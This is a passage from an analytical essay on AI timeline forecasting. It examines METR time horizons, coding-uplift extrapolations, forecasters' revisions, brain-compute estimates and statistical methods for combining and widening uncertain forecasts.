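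The next table shows the effect on a forecast that starts from a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the longest that METR reported for a public model in November.

| Horizon needed | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 9 months | 18 months |
| Ten years of work | 34 months | 67 months |

Even an error in today's horizon by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated would move the arrival date by only about four months at the faster growth rate. The wide error bars on individual models therefore add less uncertainty to the arrival date than the growth rate and the threshold do, though they get much of the attention.

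The shape of the trend is also still disputed. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as the faster *AI 2027* curve does. METR did not try to fit an S-shaped curve because the data showed no sign of growth levelling off, and without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated final level. Growth has since been faster than that exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet.

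Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always make it harder by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in horizons up to early 2025 may therefore come from measuring difficulty in human time rather than from faster progress. This cannot explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

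### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026 the *AI 2027* team had conceded much of the case against extrapolating horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that disagreement over the curve could produce vastly different dates. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version tracks doublings of uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero.

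Daniel Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The threshold matters less here than it did for horizons. Replacing 20 with the uplift of 32 implied by the team's full model adds only about four months.

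The starting value for uplift matters more, because the evidence for it conflicts. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff gave estimates that averaged 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 4 today gives a forecast of September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030. The disagreement is now about a measurement rather than the shape of a curve, which is an improvement because better experiments can settle it.

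The forecasters still adjust the new model's output using their own judgment. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The November forecasts depend heavily on one new input, the estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched this figure, their model gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

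The evidence behind that input is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), who had largely endorsed METR's findings a few weeks earlier, is sceptical in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. That implies that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 1.3 and overall progress by a factor of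 only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain much of the rest of the reported speed-up. He thinks the true effect of AI is larger than the OpenAI survey implies, though not by much. If he is right, the November dates rest on a number that is substantially too high, and the model's range would not reflect the error, because every simulation starts from that number.

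### How far a calibrated forecast should move

Revisions offer a way to test a range before the outcome is known. Let *T* be the arrival date. For a forecaster whose probabilities are calibrated and who uses new evidence correctly,

variance of *T* today = expected variance of *T* later + variance of the later mean.

New evidence narrows a range by showing where in it the true date probably lies, so the centre must also move. Suppose a forecaster's range has a standard deviation of 8 years today, and the forecaster expects it to be 5 years after another few years of evidence. The variance then falls from 64 to 25, and the difference of 39 is the variance of the change in the mean. Its square root is 6.2, so the mean should typically move by about 6 years, in either direction. If such moves are normally distributed, a move of 16 years or more should happen only about 1% of the time.

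The typical move can't be larger than the original standard deviation, even if the evidence removes all doubt. If the range is as wide after the evidence as before, the mean should hardly have moved. A forecaster who keeps making large moves without becoming more certain is therefore giving ranges that are too narrow or overreacting to news.

The direction of the revisions should also be unpredictable, because anyone who can tell that next year's forecast will be earlier should already have an earlier forecast today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says many of the November revisions looked like people making up for earlier failures to revise, since the companies had been reporting faster progress for months. If so, those revisions were partly predictable. Tadepalli calls the revisions "suspiciously asymmetric" but concludes instead that people are now moving too fast. As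 evidence against the importance of automated research, he notes, for example, that Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in 2026 although its research seems to have sped up less than Anthropic's.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Many AI forecasts include a chance that the event never happens, so they have no mean date. The calculation below adapts the test by using medians instead, measuring the wait on a logarithmic scale, and deriving the standard deviation from the gap between the 10th percentile and the median.

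In August 2026, Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was 10 months away and his median was 41 months away, so one standard deviation was a factor of about 3. In November, he and his colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. An AI that can replace researchers should also be able to replace software engineers, so their medians for the Automated Coder are very unlikely to be later than the end of 2027, which is 16.5 months after the August forecast.

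| Forecaster | Wait to 10th percentile in August | Wait to median in August | Smallest move by November, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 5 months | 15 months | 0 |
| Halstead | 5 months | 29 months | 0.4 |
| Lifland | 10 months | 41 months | 0.8 |

None of these moves is too large for the forecaster's range as a whole, but Lifland's is large for three months. A move of 0.8 standard deviations would be typical only if the new evidence removed about two thirds of the variance. If evidence arrived at an even pace over the 41 months to his median, three months of evidence would remove about 7% of the variance, and the typical move would be 0.27 standard deviations. Lifland's move was at least three times that size. On the same assumption, Halstead's move could be as small as 1.3 times the typical one.

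Evidence arrives unevenly. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, and one report based on such access can be more informative than a year of public benchmark scores. In the forecasters' own models, a speed-up of this size had a probability below 4%, which is the more direct sign of overprecision.

Their earlier revisions went in both directions. The new model of late 2025 moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027. His forecasts of broader milestones also went back and forth. *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that a few years ago his median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 2027. By early 2026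 his median for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. A range that wide has a standard deviation of at least nine years, so moving three years later and then two or three years earlier is well within it.

Forethought cites a chart in which the Metaculus crowd's average forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Measured from the start of that period, the expected wait fell from 50 years to 10, a factor of five. For that to be a one-standard-deviation move, the crowd's original 80% range would have had to run from about 6 years to almost 400. If the range was narrower, the forecast moved further than even learning AGI's actual arrival date should typically have moved it. This case is harder to judge, however, because the crowd isn't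 one forecaster and some of the change may have come from new people joining.

In Katja Grace's surveys, AI researchers' forecasts moved much less. Their expected wait for advanced AI fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023, but the 80% ranges of the combined forecasts ran from years to centuries, so a change of that size is unsurprising.

A few revisions by one forecaster are weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster will sometimes get surprising news several times in a row. With three independent, normally distributed revisions, the typical revision would have to be 1.6 times the size expected from a calibrated forecaster to be significant at the usual 5% level. With thirty, 1.2 times would be enough. No AI forecaster has published thirty comparable revisions with full ranges, and pooling several forecasters helps less than it seems to, because a single report led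 many of them to revise their forecasts in November.

The test also detects only one kind of failure. A forecaster who gives a narrow range and ignores all new evidence passes the test because their forecast never changes.

### Differences of definition and of belief

In 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in about 2050, while the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Part of this gap exists because the forecasts are about different milestones. AGI usually means an AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research. The AI Futures Project's dates also don't account for deliberate slowdowns, which some of LEAP's experts may expect.

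The project's forecast for a broader milestone is a fairer comparison. It gives a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This milestone is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, and the project's medians are still around twenty years earlier than LEAP's, so most of the gap reflects different beliefs rather than different definitions.

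Much of the disagreement about dates concerns what happens after AI research is automated. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated researchers soon produce an AI that excels at everything else. Tadepalli points out that people with later dates usually dispute this step, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. Even people who accept the step disagree about dates. Mowshowitz expects automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

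Forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, though their distributions overlapped considerably. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier.

### Whether all the ranges can be calibrated

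The three August ranges for the Automated Coder overlap from June 2027 to April 2030, so all three would contain the true date if it fell in that period. Over many questions, however, calibrated ranges must be at least wide enough to reflect how much the forecasts differ.

For any one question, the average squared error of a group's central estimates is

(error of the group's mean)² + variance of the estimates around that mean.

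If every forecaster is calibrated, the variance stated in their ranges must on average equal the squared error of their forecasts. Their average stated variance must therefore be at least as large as the variance between their forecasts, and larger if the group's mean is ever wrong.

LEAP's experts narrowly fail this test. Disagreement between experts makes up 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and individual uncertainty makes up 49%. If those are shares of the variance, the stated ranges would be slightly too narrow even if the panel's mean were always exactly right. If the mean instead misses by about as much as an expert's own standard deviation, the total squared error is (51 + 49)/49, or about two, times the stated variance, and the ranges are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

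This is an average over the panel's questions and members. Some experts may be well calibrated while others are far too confident, and the split could differ between AGI dates and the other questions. But the average shows, before any outcomes are known, that the panel as a whole is somewhat overprecise. Each expert knows that equally informed people disagree, but most do not seem to have widened their ranges enough to reflect this.

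### The case for broad timelines

Forethought's essay argues for this adjustment. Its author thinks choosing between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake, because intelligent and well-informed people disagree too much. One's peers see the matter more clearly about half the time, but a narrow range implies that they almost never do. Many of the experts whom people quote for a single year also have broad distributions. The author's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

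A single date does not show how wide a forecast's range is. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. By this forecast, people who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be unprepared almost two thirds of the time.

Forethought warns planners against using uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date is convenient or to wait until the date becomes clear. The essay also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. Its author puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so such projects will usually have their effect before it arrives.

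Others reply that people should still plan mainly for early dates, because society is least prepared for them and a late arrival leaves time to change course. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their November forecast that companies urgently need to pause or slow development. Forethought partly agrees. It recommends that governments and academics give more weight to early dates than the probabilities alone would justify, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against one.

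How much effort should go into preparing for early AI depends partly on how much more valuable preparation is if AI comes early. Suppose there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, preparation for that case is three times as valuable, and each doubling of effort on either case adds as much benefit as the previous doubling. The best share of effort for the early case is then 0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8), or 43%. The share exceeds half only if early preparation is more than four times as valuable. With a 50% chance of early arrival, three times as valuable would justify a 75% share. A broad range is therefore compatible with a strong emphasis on early dates, but how strong depends on the probabilities.

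Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year. His position is close to Forethought's, although he expects much earlier dates.

A wide range can also miss early dates. The Forethought forecast gives only a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, so its range starts in 2029 and spans almost a century. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, there is a substantial chance that this range starts too late.

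## Combining estimates made by different methods

Forecasters who do not trust any single model can triangulate, which means estimating the same quantity in several ways and combining the results. This works best when the methods fail for different reasons. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform any mental task that a brain can, given the right software. Cotra's estimate of training compute builds on Carlsmith's estimate.

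### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Neurons fire roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
2. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
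3. A model must also work out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires. Allowing 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second for each neuron gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ again.
4. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning fits within the same budget. He expects other kinds of signal to add little, because they are slower, less precisely targeted or rarer.

Other modelling choices give much higher figures. Updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a signal arrives, would take at least 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. One very detailed model of a single neuron could imply 10²¹ for the whole brain.

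The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate, and scales the computation required up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second could match the retina. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which raises the whole-brain estimate by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex, using a program that classifies images, but he calls two of its inputs "very made-up".

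The limit method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7×10²¹ FLOP per second.

The communication method compares how fast information moves through brains and computers. Carlsmith reports two such estimates in his summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, but did not check either.

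| Method | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina, Moravec's estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina, neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most about 7×10²¹ |
| Communication, compared with one AI chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith combined these figures by judgment rather than with a formula. He found the mechanistic range plausible and took the visual cortex as weak evidence that it was not far too low. He gave even less weight to the higher figures from the retina. He thought very large requirements were unlikely because of the limit method and because several experts were confident that the brain operates well below that limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a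 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹.

The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ has no stated probability, so it can't be read as an 80% or 90% range. If the median were 10¹⁵ and the chance of exceeding 10²¹ were a full 10%, a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale would have a standard deviation of 4.7 orders of magnitude, and only a third of the distribution would lie between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Carlsmith puts the chance of exceeding 10²¹ below 10% but does not say how far below, so the share within the range should be higher than a third.

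### Bounds and estimates

The mechanistic, functional and communication methods each estimate an amount of computation that would be enough, so each gives a rough upper bound on the minimum. None of the four methods estimates the minimum itself. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge after counting the bricks in an existing one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

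The limit method is meant to give an upper bound, but the bound could be too low. In theory, a brain could perform complicated computations while erasing very few bits, and reproducing them with ordinary arithmetic might then take more FLOP than the limit allows. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely.

A ceiling should be used to remove most of the probability above it, but it should not be averaged with the other figures. Averaging an estimate of 10¹⁵ with a ceiling of 7×10²¹ on a logarithmic scale gives about 3×10¹⁸, but the ceiling is no reason to raise the estimate.

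### A method that does not start from the brain

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" estimates training compute from the performance of language models. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much training a model would need before experts could not tell its scientific writing from a human's. They assumed such a model would be at least as competent as the human.

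The calculation uses a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind fitted to hundreds of models. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>,

where *N* is the number of adjustable parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. *E* reflects the unpredictability of human writing itself, so no model can do better. The excess above *E* measures how much the model's writing differs from a human's. If the excess halves, a judge must read twice as much text to detect the difference.

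Two other inputs are guesses by Epoch AI's staff. The first is how much text must pass as human, for which a staff poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The second is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, for which the staff's median was 53.

A tenfold change in either of these guesses moves the computation required by 6.5 orders of magnitude, because with the best mix of parameters and text, the excess is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.154. The central guesses give about 10³⁵ FLOP, and the uncertainty in the two guesses alone gives an 80% range about 18 orders of magnitude wide. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's forecast for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. They argue that experiments could narrow their own range, for example by measuring how quickly people detect a model's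 writing.

The result is also an upper bound, because a model can be competent without resembling a human, as Go programs are. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) calls it a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it also depends on the scaling law continuing to hold. The law's fit to past data is in doubt too. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports that Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data, and that correcting them would bring the forecast dates forward.

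Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* turns the bound into an estimate by multiplying its distance above 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, a factor chosen by judgment. For example, a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP becomes 10³⁵. With projections of spending, chips and algorithms, the model gives a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Convergence Analysis reports a median of 2033 from a version of the same model. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett gave a personal estimate of about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

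### What agreement is worth

Before the 5/7 adjustment, the Direct Approach's central figure of 10³⁵ FLOP is close to the median of Cotra's distribution, although the two methods use different evidence. But Cotra's distribution has a standard deviation of nearly five orders of magnitude and the Direct Approach's is about seven, so this agreement does not mean the requirement is known to within an order of magnitude or two. If the two methods' errors were independent, the best combination would have a standard deviation of 3.9 orders of magnitude, however closely the central figures agreed.

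The gain is smaller when errors are correlated. Suppose *n* estimates each have a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. Each error then has a shared part with variance *r*σ² and a separate part with variance (1 − *r*)σ². Averaging divides the separate part by *n* but leaves the shared part unchanged, so

standard deviation of the average = σ × √[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

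The table applies this formula to estimates that are each uncertain by two orders of magnitude.

| Correlation | Average of 4 estimates | Average of 100 estimates | Independent estimates that 4 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Estimates with correlated errors also agree more closely. If each estimate is typically wrong by two orders of magnitude and the correlation is 0.8, the typical scatter among them is only 0.9 orders of magnitude. The agreement between early measurements of the speed of light was misleading for this reason.

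Methods for forecasting AI share several sources of error. Some, for example, use the same data. In Carlsmith's study, the mechanistic method and the comparison with supercomputers both count signals crossing synapses, so an error in the firing rate would shift both estimates in the same direction. Similarly, many recent timeline forecasts depend on METR's time horizons.

The Direct Approach and Biological Anchors estimate the compute requirement differently, but both convert it into a date by projecting the same trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. If algorithms improve faster than expected, both dates will be too late. Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Timelines to transformative AI* notes that many predictions assume more computation will keep producing more capable AI.

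The forecasters also belong to a small community. Carlsmith's project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic. Carlsmith thanks Cotra, Davidson, Grace and Karnofsky for comments. Barnett and Besiroglu also thank Davidson, and Epoch AI thanks Kokotajlo for feedback on its interactive model. Such comments catch mistakes, but they also make it harder for forecasters to reach an estimate without knowing what the others expect. Carlsmith warns that, because of how he found the experts he interviewed, they may have been more sympathetic than average to low estimates.

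Nobody has measured the correlation between these methods. It is probably lower for compute requirements, where the evidence differs more, than for dates.

### What disagreement is worth

Disagreement is more informative, because it can prove that at least some of the stated ranges are too narrow. Physicists measure it with the Birge ratio, named after the same Raymond Birge who compiled the physical constants. For *n* estimates *x*ᵢ with standard deviations *u*ᵢ, they first calculate a mean *m* that weights each estimate by 1/*u*ᵢ². The ratio is then

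√{Σ[(*x*ᵢ − *m*)/*u*ᵢ]² / (*n* − 1)}.

It should be close to 1 if the errors are independent and the stated uncertainties are right.

Suppose three methods estimate a compute requirement at 10²⁴, 10²⁷ and 10³⁰ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. In log₁₀ units, the weighted mean is 27, with a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.6. The outer estimates are each three of their own standard deviations from the mean, so the squared deviations sum to 9 + 0 + 9 = 18. Dividing by two, one less than the number of estimates, and taking the square root gives a Birge ratio of 3. Multiplying the standard deviation of the mean by this ratio widens the result to 27 ± 1.7.

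The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard compilation of particle measurements, uses this ratio as a "scale factor". If the ratio is above 1, the group multiplies the uncertainty of the average by it and leaves the central value unchanged. Since the group cannot tell which experiments understated their errors, it assumes that all did so equally. If the ratio is below 1, the group does not narrow the range. When the disagreement is very large, it may publish no average, which would be a reasonable response to the three estimates above.

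Even ± 1.7 is too narrow, because three estimates give only a rough idea of their scatter. The usual correction for small samples replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. This widens the 80% range from 24.8–29.2 to 23.7–30.3, which includes all three estimates.

Not all physicists accept the scale factor. According to *Heavy Flavor Averaging Group* (Takahashi, 2026), another team that averages particle measurements usually leaves its uncertainties unscaled and reports how poorly the data agree. *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (Erler and Ferro-Hernandez, 2020) proposes a method that allows for unknown systematic effects. The Particle Data Group itself acknowledges that no procedure works well both when the outlier is wrong and when the majority is wrong, and that the majority is wrong fairly often.

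The scale factor also cannot detect an error that every method shares. Excluding the limit method, the six estimates from Carlsmith in the table have central values of about 10¹³·⁵, 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵, 10¹⁵·⁵, 10¹⁶·⁷ and 10¹⁸, with a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.7. But the scatter reflects only the part of each error that the methods don't share. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same scatter implies a standard deviation of 1.8 for the average, and a correlation of 0.8 implies 3.5. The width of the combined range therefore depends mostly on a correlation that can't be determined from the estimates themselves.

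### Three ways to combine two forecasts

Suppose one forecaster's distribution for a compute requirement has a median of 10³⁰ FLOP and another's has a median of 10³⁶. Both are normal on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. There are three common ways to combine them:

- **Weighting by precision** treats the forecasts as separate measurements, as in the Birge example.
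- **Averaging probabilities** takes the mean of the two probabilities for every possible value.
- **Averaging percentiles** takes the midpoint of the two 10th percentiles, of the two medians, and so on.

| Method | 80% range, log₁₀ FLOP | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Either forecast alone | 27.4–32.6 or 33.4–38.6 | 5.1 |
| Weighting by precision | 31.2–34.8 | 3.6 |
| Weighting by precision, with the scale factor | 29.2–36.8 | 7.7 |
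| Averaging percentiles | 30.4–35.6 | 5.1 |
| Averaging probabilities | 28.3–37.7 | 9.4 |

All the combined forecasts have a median of 10³³, but the widest range is 2.6 times as wide as the narrowest.

Weighting forecasts by their precision is appropriate when their errors are independent and their stated uncertainties are accurate. These conditions are unlikely to both hold here, because the forecasts differ by more than their stated uncertainties would suggest. Each forecaster would give the combined "80%" range only a 27% chance of containing the true value.

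Averaging probabilities is right when the forecasts rest on incompatible assumptions and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. If one theory implies a requirement near 10³⁰ and another implies one near 10³⁶, the true requirement is probably near one of those values. The average keeps both peaks and gives less probability to values around 10³³.

Averaging percentiles is reasonable when forecasters have the same evidence and differ mainly because of small, random variations in judgment. It gives the same width as the correlation formula with *r* = 1, so it assumes that a second forecast adds no information about the size of the error. The width also doesn't depend on how far apart the medians are, so the combined range would be 5.1 orders of magnitude wide even if they were twenty orders of magnitude apart.

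Averaging the probabilities of calibrated forecasters can make the combined range too wide. The combined variance is the average of their stated variances plus the variance between their central estimates, even though averaging the central estimates removes some error. If the individual ranges are too narrow, as in Cooke's expert panels, the extra width helps correct for that.

### Sixteen climate experts

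Hammitt and Shlyakhter compared averaging probabilities with a more elaborate version of precision weighting. They used interviews in which 16 climate scientists gave 17 probability distributions (one scientist gave two) for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most were consistent with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) range at the time, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but one ran only from 0.06 to 1.0 °C.

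Averaging the experts' probabilities put most of the combined probability between 1 and 5 °C, with or without the unusual expert. A Bayesian combination instead treats each expert's distribution as new evidence and multiplies the distributions together, with an adjustment for dependence. An expert who assigns zero probability to a value therefore rules it out, even if all the others consider it likely. With all the experts included, the Bayesian result was confined to 0.7–1.0 °C, the only interval they all thought possible. Without the unusual expert, it gave a 98% range of 1.6 to 2.8 °C, narrower than most of the individual experts' ranges.

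Extending the tails of each expert's distribution made the Bayesian result much less sensitive to the unusual expert, but the result remained narrow. It hardly changed even when Hammitt and Shlyakhter assumed that any two experts had a 90% chance of erring in the same direction. With normal errors, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.95. If the experts' ranges were equally wide, the correlation formula would make the combined range only about 2% narrower than a single expert's. Some of the narrowness therefore probably comes from their formula for dependence.

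The averaged distribution matched the IPCC's range, but most of the experts had helped to produce the IPCC's assessments, so the match does not validate the distribution. For the same reason, Hammitt and Shlyakhter considered it untenable to assume that the experts' judgments were independent. Comparing the methods shows how much the choice between them matters, but not which is more accurate. Hammitt and Shlyakhter do cite limited evidence that simple averages often perform nearly as well as Bayesian methods.

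### Weighting models of AI timelines

Epoch AI has tried to combine published timelines for transformative AI. Eight staff members weighted each of five models by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate.

| Model | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Chance of transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
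| Semi-informative priors, based on how long AI research has gone without success | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
| Past shifts in the rate of economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Rate of major discoveries in AI | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |

Averaging the probabilities with these weights gave a 10th percentile of 2032, a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. The staff disagreed widely about the weights. Applying each person's weights to the last column gives a chance by 2050 of 16% to 41%, depending on the person.

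Epoch AI instead averaged the log odds of five forecasts based on judgment, including those of Metaculus and Samotsvety, because each forecaster had supposedly considered all the evidence rather than relying on one set of assumptions. The result had a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2045 and a 90th percentile of 2107. These five forecasts are not independent either, since Cotra's later forecast used an updated version of Biological Anchors and Karnofsky's drew on several of the models above.

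Epoch AI warns that the combined dates depend even more on how the models are combined than on their weights. Averaging percentiles would work especially badly because the model based on major discoveries has a median after the year 3000. Even with a weight of 3%, that model would make the average of the medians almost three decades later. When Epoch AI averaged probabilities, the same model could change the chance of arrival by any date by at most about three percentage points.

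## Widening a range that is too narrow

Combining forecasts can widen a range when the forecasters disagree, but many published ranges come from one person or one model. To correct such a range, researchers can change how they ask for it, or readers can multiply its width by an inflation factor.

### Changing the question

The simplest change is to ask for the two ends of the range separately. This improved coverage in Soll and Klayman's work, but it does not always help. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) asked 103 people to forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. The ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, whether people gave a whole 90% range or separate 5th and 95th percentiles. The ranges made from separate percentiles were 40% wider on average, partly because a few people gave extreme values.

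Haran and colleagues proposed a different remedy, subjective probability interval estimates (SPIES), in which people assign probabilities across the whole scale. The Pittsburgh participants saw nine temperature bands, from below 40°F to 110°F or above, and gave each a probability so that the total was 100%. To get a 90% range, the researchers started with the most probable band and added neighbouring bands until the total reached 90%. These ranges contained the actual temperature 88% of the time.

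The temperatures on the target days were all between 67 and 73°F, so the experiment was close to one question asked 103 times. A second experiment, on temperatures in Washington, had the same weakness. In that one, SPIES ranges contained the right temperature 74% of the time and ordinary ranges 29%. The third experiment is better evidence, because 334 people estimated the years in which 16 different US presidents were first elected. SPIES ranges contained the right year 77% of the time and ordinary ranges 54%. The midpoints were equally accurate, but the SPIES ranges were twice as wide (36 years against 18).

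In the third experiment, people who had already used SPIES gave ordinary ranges averaging 20.8 years wide, compared with 15.6 years for people who had not yet used it. If this effect were reliable, SPIES could serve as training. But in later experiments, Haran, in *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, found that the effect appeared when participants had seen the values they were estimating for a moderate time, but not for a very short or very long time. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, could not replicate the effect on later ranges.

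Hu and Simmons also doubted that SPIES makes people less confident. People who see a row of bands may feel obliged to put some probability in each, even in those they consider impossible, which would widen the range without changing what they believe. In ten experiments, participants made a prediction and rated how likely it was to be right or nearly right, and some also filled in a distribution. In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their guesses were within five points of the actual score 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance at about 60%. Fans who had filled in a distribution put it about four percentage points higher than those who had only made a guess. Across the experiments, filling in a distribution usually raised confidence and never clearly lowered it, although the resulting ranges were mostly wider than ordinary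 ones.

Readers of a published range mainly need good coverage, so SPIES can help them even if it leaves the forecaster's confidence unchanged. It is less useful to a forecaster who wants to make better decisions, and it does not remove all overprecision. The participants in Soll and colleagues' experiments also gave probabilities for fixed bands, and their answers were still far too concentrated.

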